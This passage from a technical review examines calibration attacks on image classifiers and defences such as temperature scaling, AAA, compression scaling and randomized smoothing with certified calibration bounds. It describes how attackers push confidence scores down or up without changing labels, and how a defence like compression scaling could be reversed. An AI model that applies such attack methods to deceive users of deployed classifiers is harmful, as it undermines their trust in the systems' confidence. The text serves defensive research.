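Whether a network was originally overconfident or underconfident explains part of the variation in the table. The ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 was overconfident, so temperature scaling lowers its scores and moves its confidence in correct answers even further from 1. In the four combinations of network and dataset where the network was underconfident, temperature scaling raises the scores, which works against the attack, and ECE after the attack was 0.05 to 0.10 lower.

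Splines did much better on Caltech-101, but judging by the query counts, better correction may not be the only cause. The attack on the ResNet-50 there took 183 queries on average without a defence. With splines, the average was 4.5 and the median was 150, which can't both describe the same images. The average probably leaves out failed searches. If the fitted curve is nearly flat over some range of scores, a random search stalls because its changes produce no improvement. An attacker with the model's weights would not have this problem.

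The researchers also tried choosing a temperature for each image. Their version of multi-domain temperature scaling finds the best $T$ for clean, underconfident and overconfident images separately, then predicts each image's $T$ from its features. It ended at 0.617, no better than no defence, apparently because the features did not indicate which attack an image had undergone. Two training methods meant to improve calibration or smooth the loss, DCA and SAM, ended at 0.604 and 0.609.

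### Misleading the attacker's search

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which Chen and colleagues published in 2022, slightly changes the logits the system returns so that a search relying on them moves in the wrong direction. Square Attack then discards input changes that harm the classifier and keeps useless ones. AAA cut ECE after the attack from 0.606 to 0.225 on the ResNet-50.

AAA works only against attackers who depend on the returned scores. The black-box version of ACE uses only the target's labels, so false scores would not hinder it. An attacker with the weights can calculate the true scores. AAA also worsens calibration on clean images for some networks. On CIFAR-100, the vision transformer's ECE before any attack was 0.106 with AAA and 0.064 without it.

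### Compression scaling

Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling for these attacks. Their reasoning is that a good classifier is usually right and confident, so an attacker does the most damage by lowering scores, and the defence should raise them again. It divides the range of scores into equal bins and moves each bin, in order, into a narrow band at the top. If the band covers the top three of 15 bins, this amounts to

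$$\kappa' = 0.8 + 0.2\,\kappa$$

For each image, the method then searches for the temperature that produces the new score, so the label doesn't change.

Compression scaling had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. But $\kappa'$ rises whenever $\kappa$ does, so compression scaling keeps the scores in the order the attacker left them. In the ten-prediction example, the attack that reverses the order moves the eight right answers to 0.55 and the two wrong ones to 0.95. Compression scaling turns these into 0.91 and 0.99. With 15 bins, ECE falls from 0.55 to 0.27, but AURC stays at 0.49 because the wrong answers still have the highest confidence.

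The researchers knew that the method relies on the order of the confidence scores. They assumed that raising the confidence of wrong answers is slow enough that most of them would stay near the bottom, so an operator could still discard the lowest-scoring share. But in their own CIFAR-100 results, the ResNet-50's wrong answers ended up with far higher scores than its right ones, so discarding the lowest scores would throw away mostly correct answers.

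Compression also limits ECE for a reason that has little to do with detecting or undoing an attack. When no score can fall below 0.8, a right answer is at most 0.2 away from 1, so a classifier with accuracy $q$ has

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le 0.2\,q + (1-q)$$

For the ResNet-50, the limit is 0.30 whatever the attacker does. For a classifier that is right 60% of the time, the limit is 0.52, and even without an attack its confidence would average at least 20 percentage points above its accuracy.

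The formula would raise the ResNet-50's average confidence on clean CIFAR-100 images from 0.916 to about 0.98. That is ten percentage points above its accuracy, so its ECE should be at least 0.10. The published ECE is 0.051, which cannot come from the same setting. The published figures for Caltech-101 fit the formula well.

The attack also used about as many queries with compression scaling as without it, averaging 64 with it and 73 without. If the attack had been working on the compressed scores, the top class would always have led by at least 0.6, and the underconfidence search could never have reached its stopping point. The researchers therefore probably attacked the original scores and corrected the results afterwards. An attacker who knew about the defence could reverse the formula to recover the original scores and continue the attack. The limit on ECE would still hold, but the attack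 would still damage the order of the confidence scores.

An operator with a fixed threshold also has to change it, because every compressed score is at least 0.8 and a system that accepts anything above 0.8 would accept nearly everything.

### Adding noise to obtain a guarantee

None of the methods so far gives a guarantee for individual scores. Randomized smoothing, the method that guarantees decisions for Dirichlet models, can also limit the confidence score. Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed that if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker can move the input by an $L_2$ distance of at most $r$, the confidence averaged over the noise stays between

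$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $r$ equal to half of $\sigma$, a confidence of 0.90 can fall to 0.78 or rise to 0.96. With $r$ equal to $\sigma$, the range is 0.61 to 0.99. In practice the limits are slightly wider, to allow for sampling error.

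An operator could use these bounds to set a safe threshold. Distance is symmetric, so the bounds around the received input also cover the original input's score. If $r$ is half of $\sigma$, accepting only scores above 0.91 ensures that an overconfidence attack cannot get an input accepted if its original score was below 0.80. However, the higher threshold rejects more ordinary inputs and makes underconfidence attacks easier.

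Obadinma and colleagues tried smoothing on 100 images from CIFAR-100, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The average lower limit on confidence did not differ dramatically between clean and attacked images. But the share of images that the smoothed classifier provably got right fell from 74% to 59% under the underconfidence attack, and was 76% under the overconfidence attack. The attacked images kept their predicted labels on the ordinary ResNet-50, but not on the smoothed one.

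The formula gives no guarantee against these attacks because their budget allows an $L_2$ distance of about 19, or 76 times $\sigma$. The attacks also targeted the unsmoothed network, so they tested only how well the damage transfers to the smoothed one.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that smoothing appeared to withstand attacks not designed against it, but failed on the models tested when the attacker took it into account. Failures outside the guaranteed distance would not contradict the theorem behind smoothing. The paper describes its evaluation as partial, both for smoothing and for input purification, which tries to clean the input before it reaches the model. Cleaning steps with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, need careful testing because an attacker can replace them with an approximation when computing gradients.

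### Four attacks in one formula

Limits on single scores do not say how badly a whole set of predictions could be miscalibrated. Emde and colleagues address that question, and they begin with a general form of the attack:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \eta\, L\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,\omega\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ \hat{y}(x+\delta) = \hat{y}(x)$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\omega$ is either the predicted class or the true one, and $\eta$ is $+1$ to lower that class's probability or $-1$ to raise it. Lowering the true class reduces confidence in right answers and usually raises it in wrong ones, much as ACE does. They ran up to 100 gradient steps and stopped when a step changed the label. These are the results for ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255, as ECE in per cent:

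| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the predicted class (underconfidence) | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise the predicted class (overconfidence) | 23.72 | 0.91 |
| Lower the true class | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raise the true class | 1.06 | 7.36 |

The overconfidence attack on the ordinary network came close to the largest ECE it could reach, the network's error rate of about 24%. The attack that lowers the true class's probability damaged calibration almost twice as much because it lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones.

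### Bounding the error of a whole set of predictions

Given a lower limit $\ell_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$ for each score, the worst Brier score follows directly, with right answers at their lower limits and wrong ones at their upper limits:

$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{top}} \le \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-\ell_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right]$$

In the ten-prediction example, suppose $r$ is half of $\sigma$ and smoothing guarantees all ten labels. Confidence in the right answers can fall from 0.90 to 0.78 and confidence in the wrong ones can rise from 0.40 to 0.60, so the Brier score can rise from 0.04 to at most 0.11. Within these limits, every right answer still scores above every wrong one. Emde and colleagues bound the Brier score and ECE, but the same worst-case scores would also give the worst AURC, which would be more useful for selective prediction.

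In tests on ImageNet, an $L_2$ input change of 0.25 increased the Brier score of lightly smoothed networks by up to about 100%, and that of strongly smoothed networks by less than 50%. Strong smoothing protects better against large changes but worsens accuracy and calibration when changes are small.

The worst ECE depends on all the predictions together, so Emde and colleagues write the search for it as a mixed-integer program. The program assigns each prediction a bin and a score that lies within both that bin and the prediction's own limits. A standard solver handles 7,000 predictions and 15 bins in under two minutes on one graphics card.

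The result, called the approximate certified calibration error, is not a strict guarantee. The solver searches for the largest ECE, and if it stops short of the maximum, the result is too low. Another search method gave values up to 0.2 lower than this solver's. The result can also be too high, because the limits on each score allow combinations of scores that may be impossible for any real image. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, the Brier bound has only this second weakness.

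Both bounds also leave out every input for which smoothing cannot guarantee the label. For CIFAR-10 and an $L_2$ change of 1.0, the networks with the best provable accuracy were provably right on only 35% to 38% of the images.

### Training for a tighter bound

The training method in the same paper, adversarial calibration training, looks for changes that most increase the Brier score or the approximate bound on ECE, then adjusts the network to classify the changed images well. Emde and colleagues applied it for ten more epochs to networks that had already had adversarial training for smoothing. These are the bounds on ECE for CIFAR-10, in per cent, with the best result for each method among networks of similar provable accuracy:

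| $L_2$ change | Already trained network | More of the same training | Brier version | ECE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.90 | 9.99 | 9.97 | 10.06 |
| 0.20 | 27.83 | 27.15 | 27.07 | 27.22 |
| 0.50 | 49.30 | 42.72 | 41.32 | 42.16 |
| 1.00 | 56.36 | 51.71 | 52.13 | 47.08 |

The column for more of the same training comes from a check in the paper's appendix. At a distance of 0.50, extra training of the old kind accounts for most of the improvement. The ECE version has a clear advantage only at 1.00, where it is about 4.6 points better than training for longer and also lowers the bound on the Brier score from 31.89 to 24.87.

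On ImageNet the gains were one to two points. The bound on ECE at a distance of 0.50 was still about 62%.

Training takes about 3% more time per attack than the adversarial training it builds on. Computing the guarantees requires far more computation. In the CIFAR-10 tests, each image required 100,000 runs of the network, which would take 100 seconds at 1,000 runs a second.

### How far the bound lies from real attacks

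The distances in the table are small. An $L_2$ change of 0.05 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is about a quarter of one brightness step per value, so saving the image would erase it. A change of 0.20 is about one step, and the bound on ECE is already 27% at that distance. On a 224-by-224 image, a change of 0.50 is about a third of a step. An attacker could concentrate the change in fewer pixels, but the total would still be small.

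The paper's attacks allow much larger perturbations than these bounds cover. With a budget of 2/255 on every value, an ImageNet image can move an $L_2$ distance of about 3, and with 8/255 a CIFAR-10 image can move about 1.7. The attacks also target ordinary and adversarially trained networks with $L_\infty$ budgets, while the bounds are for smoothed networks with $L_2$ budgets, so the gap between the two sets of figures doesn't measure how loose the bounds are. The strongest attack on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network raised its ECE to 18.8%, well below the bounds of 47% to 56% for smoothed networks at a smaller distance. That difference could mean that the bounds are loose, the attack was weak, or the networks differ.

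To test how tight the bound is, someone would have to attack the smoothed network itself, keep every change within the guaranteed distance, and compare the resulting ECE with the bound. A small gap would mean that an attacker can cause most of the damage the bound allows, while a large gap would leave room for tighter bounds.
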